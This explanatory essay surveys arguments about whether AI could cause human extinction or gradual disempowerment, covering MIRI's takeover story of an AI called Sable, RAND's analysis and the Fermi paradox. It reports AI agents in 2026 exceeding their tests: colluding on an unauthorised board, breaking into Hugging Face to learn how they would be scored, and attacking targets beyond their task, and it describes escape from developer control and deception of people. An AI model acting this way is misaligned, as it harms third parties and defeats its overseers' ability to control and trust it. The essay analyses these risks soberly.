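If experiments take up 10% of the time, research becomes only about 10 times as fast, compared with about 99 times if they take up 1%. MIRI accepts that such bottlenecks exist but expects a superintelligence to reduce them by planning each test very carefully and by using tiny machines or microorganisms that complete experiments quickly. Even a tenfold advantage would be enormous over several decades, but it would help much less in a conflict lasting a few weeks.

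Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AI systems of roughly human ability, well short of superintelligence, could defeat humanity if they quickly grew to rival it in numbers and resources. It compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization over the internet.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their view with a story about an AI called Sable. It secretly copies itself out of its developers' control, starts a pandemic, makes itself more intelligent and eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. MIRI thinks nobody can predict such details. A beginner who plays chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

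### Why people would die as a side effect

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that very smart systems would rearrange the world "for their own weird purposes, and we die as a side effect". The AI in this argument does not hate humans, whom MIRI compares to the crabgrass on a construction site.

An AI could cause those deaths by using the land, water and sunlight that people need. It could also kill people because they might threaten it. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Finally, the AI's industry could make the planet uninhabitable. MIRI thinks the heat and waste from self-replicating machinery could do so within a few months.

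Energy use would have to double about 12 times from today's level to cause a deadly moist greenhouse, according to a rough estimate from Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat. If machines could double their energy use every month, they would reach that level in about a year. But the oceans would take years to warm that much, so heat alone could hardly kill everyone in a few months. It would still eventually reach every refuge if the machines kept running.

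One objection is that an AI able to build in space would hardly need the Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that an AI indifferent to humans could use both the Sun and the Earth, as long as it got more energy from the Earth than it spent collecting it.

MIRI doesn't expect trade to protect people either. People stopped using most horses once they had cars, and a superintelligence might find machines better than people at every job. People would then survive only if the AI cared about them at least a little. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, describes even that as unlikely.

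Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot explain why humans let monkeys survive. One answer is that many people like monkeys, but nobody knows whether an AI would like people. The comparison is also only partly reassuring, since about 60% of primate species are at risk of extinction, largely because people clear their forests for other purposes.

### Criticisms of the argument

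Kraus doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI training, because engineers can stop training, test a model and change it, while nobody supervised evolution. AI companies also have to sell useful products and obey the law. Kraus adds that developers could use AI systems to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to help and still safe enough to use.

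Other reviewers thought the book took too much for granted. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found that the book did not fully explain some of its premises. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things, but later added evidence that this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would lead to punishment. This looks like a fairly kind preference about what happens to others, which is very different from a goal that a system pursues for years against opposition.

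Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people have a chance to stop Sable at each stage of the story. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could improve their security, and simpler AI models could watch the more capable ones for signs of a plot. Other advanced AI systems might help defend people, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect those systems to side with each other. Kraus finds it implausible that the company in the story does no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI even after years of plague.

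Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI would become dangerous. If its abilities grow gradually, developers can learn from the failures of each generation and make the next one safer. But if a system goes from harmless to unstoppable in one step, the first serious failure could kill everyone before developers can learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between systems that people can safely test and systems that could kill everyone, but Kraus says they do not make clear why.

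### RAND's three methods

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The researchers hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate global warming.

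In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that even if an AI could launch every nuclear warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less soot than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The RAND team considered disease a plausible means of extinction, because several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. The main obstacle was that isolated communities would stay isolated once they knew about the danger, so the AI would have to reach them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that it could neither show that disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

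Deliberate warming came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that releasing a smaller mass of these gases than the plastic people make each year could make all of Earth uninhabitable for humans. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

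A release on that scale would be very hard to hide. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in refrigeration, had risen by roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. An AI would have to release a total of more than 10,000 times that yearly increase without anyone noticing and stopping it.

RAND also considered combinations of weapons. A disease, for example, could be somewhat less deadly and still cause extinction if the same attacker could use other weapons against the survivors. RAND still concluded that none of its scenarios could cause extinction by accident, because an attacker would have to deliberately keep overcoming obstacles.

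This is compatible with MIRI's claim that people could die as a side effect, because the two arguments assume different situations. The AI in RAND's scenario has to hide its work from people who could stop it. An AI that already controlled the world's industry would not have to hide anything, and it could overheat the planet without caring whether anyone died.

### When an AI is already in control

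The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies such dangers, similarly argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The organisation argues that once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

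Much of the protection that RAND found would disappear over time. An island can close its ports during a pandemic, but it could hardly hold out for centuries against an opponent that controlled the rest of the world. In a discussion of the article, one commenter adds that a ruler can order some people to kill others, as has happened in many genocides.

The bombing of Rotterdam is weak evidence about how an AI would gain control, however. German troops were already deep inside the country, and the Dutch army was losing. The bombing worked because there was an army to follow it up, and an AI would likewise need machines or people willing to obey it. An AI would also be under more time pressure before a takeover than after it, since people might discover its plans, retrain it or build a rival.

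### Four requirements

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: an objective that leads to extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it or fail to notice, and the ability to survive without human workers.

The four requirements for extinction are probably not independent, since a system that could run factories without people would probably also be good at deceiving them. This makes extinction more likely than the number of requirements suggests. If each requirement had an independent 50% chance of being met, to take an invented figure, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%. If a single advance in AI met all four at once, and that advance had a 50% chance of happening, the chance would be 50%. This helps to explain why RAND sees several obstacles where MIRI sees mainly one, the difficulty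 of building a superintelligence at all.

### Objectives in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would score them.

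The attack supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares' argument, because the agents did serious harm while pursuing something their developers had not intended. But METR's account gives no sign that the agents wanted to hurt people or had a goal that went far beyond the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in simulations. According to a September report in The Next Web, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. It counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack.

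A person could give an AI a harmful objective, so the AI would not have to develop one by itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists deliberate misuse and loss of control as the two paths experts generally worry about. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill nearly everyone but lacked the ability.

### Control of physical systems

The incidents of 2026 mostly took place inside computer networks. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. Breaches like these could be dangerous if the systems ran a power grid or a chemical plant. But none of these reports describes an AI taking over a factory, a laboratory or a weapon.

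To act in the physical world, an AI would need robots or human help. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* says that robots can dance fairly easily but have difficulty picking up an object without crushing it, because they must apply exactly the right force. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely in many directions, and the speaker thinks the humanoid robots now on sale are nowhere near as capable.

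The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI without enough robots could steal money and hire people. These workers might not know who was employing them or what their work was for. Hiring them could make up for the lack of robots during a takeover, but not after the last workers had died.

### Persuading and deceiving people

AI systems are already very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

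A donation is a small thing to ask for, though, and usually for a good cause. To kill everyone with human help, an AI would need many people to do harmful work for a long time without understanding it or warning anyone. It might manage this by giving each person a small task that looks harmless. Hackenburg's experiments do not show whether it could keep this up for years while police, journalists and other AI systems were looking for the cause.

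Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. The agents may not have tried very hard to hide, and a more capable system could hide better. Still, a plan to manufacture enough gas to overheat the planet would have to stay hidden for far longer, unless nobody could stop it.

### Surviving without people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because it needs people to fuel and repair the power stations that supply its electricity and to replace failed chips. Only a few specialised factories can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on suppliers and skilled workers in many countries. RAND expects the infrastructure that AI relies on to shut down once enough people have died, possibly before the AI has reached isolated communities.

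To avoid this, an AI would need machines that could mine, build, repair and make more machines. If their number doubled every year, a thousand of these machines would become a million in 10 years and a billion in 20. But they could keep doubling only if they made every part themselves, including the chips. If one essential part came from people, the AI would have to keep those people alive or stockpile enough of the part to last until it could make its own.

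This is the requirement that AI systems are currently furthest from meeting. Until an AI meets it, even a hostile one has a reason to keep people alive, because it needs them. Companies already want to save money by replacing human workers with robots, and in doing so they could build much of a self-sufficient industry without any AI asking them to. A patient AI might therefore not have to build the missing factories in secret.

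## Losing control to AI without a war

Companies that replace workers with AI could weaken humanity's control over its future even if no AI system plotted against people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many small decisions that each seem sensible at the time. A manager might choose AI because it costs less than staff, and a minister might choose it because it works faster than officials. Eventually, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

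People could lose control without going extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful say in where civilization goes, and no realistic way to regain that say. That would still be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a similar "whimper", in which evolution slowly erodes humanity's potential or its core values.

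### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. Even the cruellest dictators have needed guards, clerks and farmers, and a government that starved its whole population would lose its income and its army.

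If machines did all this work, rulers and companies would have less reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. It is hard to judge how much this would matter, because no society has ever been able to do without human workers.

### An economy with few workers

According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave workers few jobs to move to.

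Competition would push companies to adopt AI. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of more computing power. A firm that required human approval for every decision might lose business to a faster rival. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected machines to take over.

People might get little warning from their wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that if AI workers multiply faster than factories and equipment, labour becomes so plentiful that wages fall. It cites Barnett's estimates of a 33% chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI will spread.

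People without wages could still live on investments or government payments. They might even grow richer while their share of the economy shrank. In a hypothetical example, people own 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems control 1%. If people's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' wealth by 20%, the two are equal after about 34 years, when people are five times as rich as at the start. After 70 years, people are 30 times as rich but own less than 1% of the total. Because they were getting richer, many people might see no reason to object until it was too late.

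### Governments without taxpayers or soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their people for taxes and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue rely less on their people, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. This effect would not be automatic, since Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs human soldiers and police.

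Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that badly mistreats their communities risks a coup. Autonomous weapons would remove that risk, and AI surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft and explain laws. If the laws became too complex for people to follow, voters would have trouble judging what their government was doing.

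### Culture made by and for machines

Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to species that compete to spread. Recipes and craft skills spread partly because they helped the people who used them. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other, an ideology that harmed people might keep spreading without human followers.

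Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much to spread it, so it is only weak evidence for a culture that no longer depends on people.

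Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous artists in North America, who use modern tools to produce remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### How one loss leads to another

Voters could tax AI companies, and governments could restrict manipulative media, but companies can also influence voters and governments. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same.

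One remedy would be for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, so that nobody would starve for lack of wages. But people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

A critic asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the three systems would not keep each other on course, given that they work fairly well now. The best answer is that automation puts pressure on all three at once. A country that limited AI to protect its people's influence might fall behind one that did not, so Kulveit and colleagues think such limits would need international coordination.

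### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues give an economic argument for how people could lose the means to live. AI-run industries might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make food and housing unaffordable. Producers might also stop making things for customers with little money and stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on.

The argument depends on the law failing to protect people. A farmer who already owns land does not have to outbid anyone to keep it. She would lose it only if she sold it, could not pay her taxes, or lived under a government that let others take it. Mass starvation would therefore require the state to fail as well as the economy.

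Loss of control would also have to go much further to kill the last survivors. The species needs only a few thousand people, so a single rich owner, government or AI system willing to feed that many could prevent extinction. One reply to the critic accepts that keeping humanity alive would take few resources, but expects that some owners or governments would rather use them for digital minds. Extinction would require every owner and government to make that choice, and Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect this.

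Pollution seems a more plausible cause of extinction than poverty, because it could kill everyone without anyone having to take the last farmland. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a personal estimate of 50% for the chance that automated industries will become able to sustain themselves without people and then destroy humanity through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. Waste heat or toxic chemicals from such industries could reach every refuge, but only if nobody with power over the machines wanted to prevent it.

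### Who would own the machines

The critic mainly objects that people would still own the companies. If AI systems received no wages, all income would go to human owners, who could use AI to invest it. If AI systems were paid, competition might push their wages down to the cost of the computing they ran on, and governments could tax anything above that. Inequality among people would probably be extreme, but some of them would still be in charge. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader notes that shareholders already profit from companies whose work they barely understand.

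Kulveit's side replies that owners often lose their position when an economy changes quickly. Wilbin quotes David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, on the English aristocrats who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Property also depends on a state willing to protect it. Someone who loses their savings can live on wages only if there is still work.

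Another commenter points out that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II was driven from the throne. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of control.

The ownership objection is a strong argument that humans would not go extinct, because even a few human owners could keep the species going. Ownership would give much less protection to the billions of people who own little. The objection also assumes that AI systems cannot accumulate property, but Salib and Goldstein propose letting them do so to prevent a war.

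### Voters and rulers

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But in one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons and eventually outnumber humans among voters. Legislators would first have to give robots the vote, so this danger is fairly easy to see coming.

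The critic doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would give up their influence, even if ordinary voters lost theirs. They are few enough to make a deal, and AI advisers could warn them of the danger. Kulveit's side answers that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them, and that an AI system built for a ministry might put the ministry's interests above the minister's. A leader might also accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

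Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios leave out organised resistance. They include feedback that worsens the loss of control, but none that slows it. He expects serious social conflict as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but think AI surveillance could suppress it. Governments would need that surveillance in place before a large movement formed, which is far from certain in a process that takes decades.

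### Faithful AI and time to respond

An AI that served its users faithfully might increase their control, since it could understand complex laws and markets better than they could. The critic thinks not letting such systems make decisions could be a serious mistake. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

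Much depends on what "faithfully" means, because a system could do exactly what its developer wanted and still help one company defeat another, with nobody looking after the public. People might also prefer AI that flatters them. The critic worked through a scenario in which companies sold flattering systems and stopped offering truthful ones, and found it more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Duvenaud's side adds that safer systems may perform worse, and competition would then push people towards the less safe ones.

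The slow pace is probably the best reason for hope. Unlike a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control would give people time to study its early stages and use AI to look for solutions. But they would have to act while they still had influence, and rising incomes could hide the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting what AI may decide or own, taxing its revenue and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

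### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Labour's share of income is the most direct measure of how much the economy depends on workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of 60% comes from a different series.

The labor share's record low is weak evidence of an effect from AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports that the share stayed near 63% in the late twentieth century and began a long decline in the early 2000s, well before modern AI. It also finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles those after earlier recessions. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks the productivity gains behind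 the fall largely came before the AI boom. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, corrects the figures for customs duties and finds no fall since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The long decline shows that labour's share can fall substantially without AI. But it fell only ten percentage points in about 25 years, and at that rate it would take roughly another 130 years to reach zero. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on AI greatly speeding up the decline.

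Evidence about AI's influence on individuals is more direct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with chatbots for signs that users were giving up their own judgement. Severe cases were rare but became gradually more common during 2025. The share of interactions showing signs of moderate vulnerability in users reached about 4% by November, and cases where users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs rose markedly from June. Some of the increase may reflect changes in who uses chatbots and what they discuss. The results show that AI can weaken some people's judgement, but that is far short of a culture that no longer needs people.

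Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about governments mainly on the comparison with oil states. They suggest tracking how much AI contributes to legislation, court decisions and security forces. The figures for security forces would probably be the most informative, because a government that used AI for all its paperwork would still depend on its people if they staffed its army and police.

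## What the silence of the galaxy says about how civilizations end

We can't check forecasts of how humanity might end against past cases on Earth, because there are none. Other planets could supply some, if civilizations have arisen there. Astronomers have searched for signs of them since about 1960 and have found none. This silence may mean that technological civilizations don't last long, or that they rarely arise.

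### The Drake equation in full

The full form of Frank Drake's equation splits the rate at which detectable civilizations appear into six factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that we could detect now. R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a share f_l of habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a share f_i of planets with life, and a share f_c of intelligent species become detectable. L is again the average lifetime of these civilizations.

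Astronomers know the first three factors fairly well. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Michael Garrett (2024) puts their product at about 0.1, or one new habitable planet every ten years. Optimists assume that one in ten of these planets produces a detectable civilization, which makes N about 0.01 × L. Many biologists suggest the share is many orders of magnitude smaller.

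If civilizations were common and long-lived, some should have spread across the galaxy. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that settling the galaxy would take between 1 million and 100 million years, while the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", and the puzzle became known as the Fermi paradox.

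### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that expands through space. The first seven are the right kind of star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth step, and the ninth is the expansion. Apparently nothing has completed all nine around any of a billion trillion stars, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter.

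*Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) points out that the improbability could also be spread over several steps. Hanson's rough guess is eleven, including nine hard biological ones. If each lets through one case in a hundred on average, the chance of passing all eleven is 1 in 10²², low enough to explain why none of 10²¹ stars has produced an expanding civilization. On that guess, humanity has about a 1% chance of getting past the last step, avoiding self-destruction or a permanent retreat from space. If the whole filter lay ahead, the odds would be far worse. Hanson (1996) put them at 1 in 10²⁰ in *Re: The Great Filter*, a mailing-list message.

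A barrier ahead need not kill anyone, however. Hanson accepts that travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks. If so, the galaxy would be silent because civilizations had stayed around their home stars, and humanity's chances of survival could still be good.

### What an empty sky implies

An invented example shows when silence should worry us. Suppose reaching humanity's present stage was either easy, and 100 other civilizations have done it, or hard, and none has. Suppose also that the future is either open, and each civilization has a 10% chance of becoming visible across the galaxy, or blocked, and none ever does. Before looking at the sky, an astronomer considers all four combinations equally likely.

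| Steps so far | Future | Probability before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Open | 25% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| Easy | Blocked | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| Hard | Open | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| Hard | Blocked | 25% | 100% | 33% |

The 0.003% is 0.9¹⁰⁰, the chance that none of the 100 civilizations becomes visible. Bayes' rule multiplies the third column by the fourth and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probability of a blocked future rises from 50% to 67%.

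If the astronomer knew that the earlier steps were easy, the same empty sky would raise her estimate from 50% to almost 100%. If she knew they were hard, her estimate would stay at 50%, because there would be no other civilizations to see. If she were 90% sure they were hard, it would rise only to about 53%.

Our own existence may not be evidence of how often species like ours evolve. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, note that all observers find that their own species evolved, however rarely that happens. They therefore leave our existence out of their calculation, but acknowledge that philosophers dispute the point.

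### Rare life as a sufficient explanation

We may not need a future barrier to explain the silence. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. Their toy example multiplies together nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If each factor has the average value of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilization, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 of them. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if the nine values are unknown and equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low values can make the whole product tiny.

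The real uncertainty is much larger, above all about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues write the share of habitable planets with life as

f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt),

where λ is the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable chemicals, V is that volume and t is the time available. Suitable conditions might exist throughout an ocean or only in thin films near hot rock. Nobody knows λ even roughly, because nobody has seen life start. They represent this ignorance with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, centred on an optimistic value of one origin of life per planet.

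The result is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy before accounting for any searches, and between 53% and 99.6% afterward. Failed radio searches of nearby stars raise the estimate only slightly, and the absence of alien settlement here raises it the most.

Fifty orders of magnitude is a judgement, and a critic might choose far fewer. But Sandberg and colleagues also combined values that other scientists had published for each factor, and still found about a 30% chance that we are alone, even though most of those scientists' own estimates put more than 100 civilizations in the galaxy.

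The silence is then mostly evidence that life rarely begins. In their calculations, it cuts the median estimate of f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. It cuts the median estimate of L, the length of time a civilization remains detectable, by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct. It would become stronger evidence if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

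Life may be unlikely to start, even though its early appearance on Earth suggests that it starts easily. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks. The two hardest would normally take 10 hours and 100 hours, so he almost always fails. When he does succeed, each of those two locks takes about 15 minutes on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, a planet with observers would have passed its hard steps fairly quickly, however improbable they were.

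### A barrier with almost no exceptions

A common ending can explain the silence only if hardly any civilization escapes it. If a million civilizations arose and 99% destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain, and just one could fill the galaxy. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that many ordinary dangers might add up to a filter, so no single danger would have to destroy nearly every civilization. The combined risk would still have to be enormous. If civilizations need 1,000 years to spread to other stars, and only one in a million survives that long, the risk of destruction must average about 75% per century.

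Nuclear or biological war seems unlikely to destroy civilizations so reliably. Some species might have a single government or little inclination to fight, and survivors of a war could rebuild. War would also have to come before a species spread across its planetary system. Hanson thinks it possible but unlikely that only one world in a million escapes both nuclear war and ecological disaster. Even that would explain only a small part of a filter that no civilization around any of a billion trillion stars has passed.

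Any society that learned to live on sunlight and recycled metal before its fuels ran out would survive resource depletion. Planets must also differ widely in how much coal and ore they have.

A planet-wide limit on energy use applies more widely, because waste heat warms any inhabited planet. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* argues more broadly that no civilization can sustain exponential growth, so none fills the galaxy. But a civilization that stopped growing could survive and send radio signals for millions of years, and one that approached the limit would have good reason to move its industry into space, where we might see it.

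### AI before spaceflight

Garrett proposes that AI is the filter because it arrives while everything a species values is still on one planet. Improving AI mainly takes computation, whereas settling another planet takes energy, new materials and protection from a very harsh environment. He thinks AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take many decades or centuries.

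AI could cause a catastrophe in two ways. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons, and its decisions, made too fast for anyone to follow, might escalate into a nuclear war. Or a superintelligent AI might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. A species living on several planets could survive the loss of one and learn from the disaster. But this protection seems doubtful against a superintelligent AI, which could probably cross space more easily than people can.

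Garrett expects the same sequence on every inhabited planet, which gives an L of about 100 to 200 years. With N at about 0.01 × L, only one or two civilizations would exist in the galaxy at any time. Radio telescopes see only a small part of the sky at once, so they would probably miss them.

This shows that his hypothesis fits the silence, but many others fit it equally well. If one habitable planet in a thousand, instead of one in ten, produced a civilization, an average lifetime of 15,000 years would give the same N as 150 years does in his calculation. His 150-year lifetime comes from his assumptions about the pace of AI and spaceflight, not from astronomical observations.

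### Whether we would see the machines

The main objection is that an AI able to destroy its makers could expand in their place. It would not need air or food, it could make long journeys, and its industry could be as visible as theirs. Garrett himself writes that a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space. Hanson made a similar point in 1998, arguing that an ecological disaster could be a filter only if it struck before a civilization had machine intelligence.

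Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates how little energy and time it could take to expand across the galaxy. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. It could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, or 0.1% of the galaxy's age. If probes could build more probes from local material, a single launch site would eventually be enough to cover the galaxy.

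One possible reply is that a civilization and its machines die together, as they might in a nuclear war that AI escalated. An AI could also kill people before it had learned to maintain its own power stations and chip factories. This reply doesn't depend on an AI's goals, but it does require nearly every AI to act too soon, since one that waited until it could maintain itself would be free to expand.

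Other replies concern motives. Ivliev reports Sergey Popov's proposal that rational AI systems would see little point in conquering a galaxy. This would explain the silence only if almost every such system, on every planet where one arose, reached the same conclusion. According to Hanson, even machines sent only to destroy rivals would gain by settling where they landed, since they could then build more of themselves.

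The machines might be here unnoticed. Ivliev expects successful expansion to be slow and quiet. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks it would be hard to tell asteroids mined by probes from natural ones, though nuclear reactors on the Moon could have left unusual isotope ratios. Telescopes have found no stars surrounded by solar collectors, but they could have missed a few small machines nearby. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technology shortens the period in which a civilization is detectable.

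The objection therefore seems strong against AI as an explanation of the silence, but much weaker as reassurance about AI on Earth. If civilizations are so rare that no other AI exists within view, we should expect an empty sky however dangerous AI is. A selection effect could also mislead us, because if alien machines had reached the solar system long ago and used up its planets, no humans would have evolved to notice them.

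### A 5,000-year bound

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate how long civilizations could last on average if life and intelligence were common. They assume that the galaxy has about a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for 5 billion years, and that a share f of them produces one technological civilization each. The expected number of civilizations at any time is then

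N = 1,000,000 × f × L / 5,000,000,000.

If every such planet produces a civilization (f = 1), N is 1 or less only if L is 5,000 years or less.

Rahvar and Rouhani say this is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. They set f at 1, citing life's early start on Earth and a tendency of evolution towards complexity. Hanson's locks weaken the first argument, and a tendency towards complexity need not lead to radio telescopes. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilization, the bound would be 5 million years. The paper also cites an estimate of 250,000 planets, which raises the bound to 20,000 years even if f is 1.

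The evidence also doesn't require N to be no more than 1. Radio signals can take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so several civilizations could exist at once without finding each other. Rahvar and Rouhani accept that average lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years would still fit the silence. On their assumptions, the silence becomes hard to explain only if average lifetimes are much longer.

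### Falling birth rates as the filter

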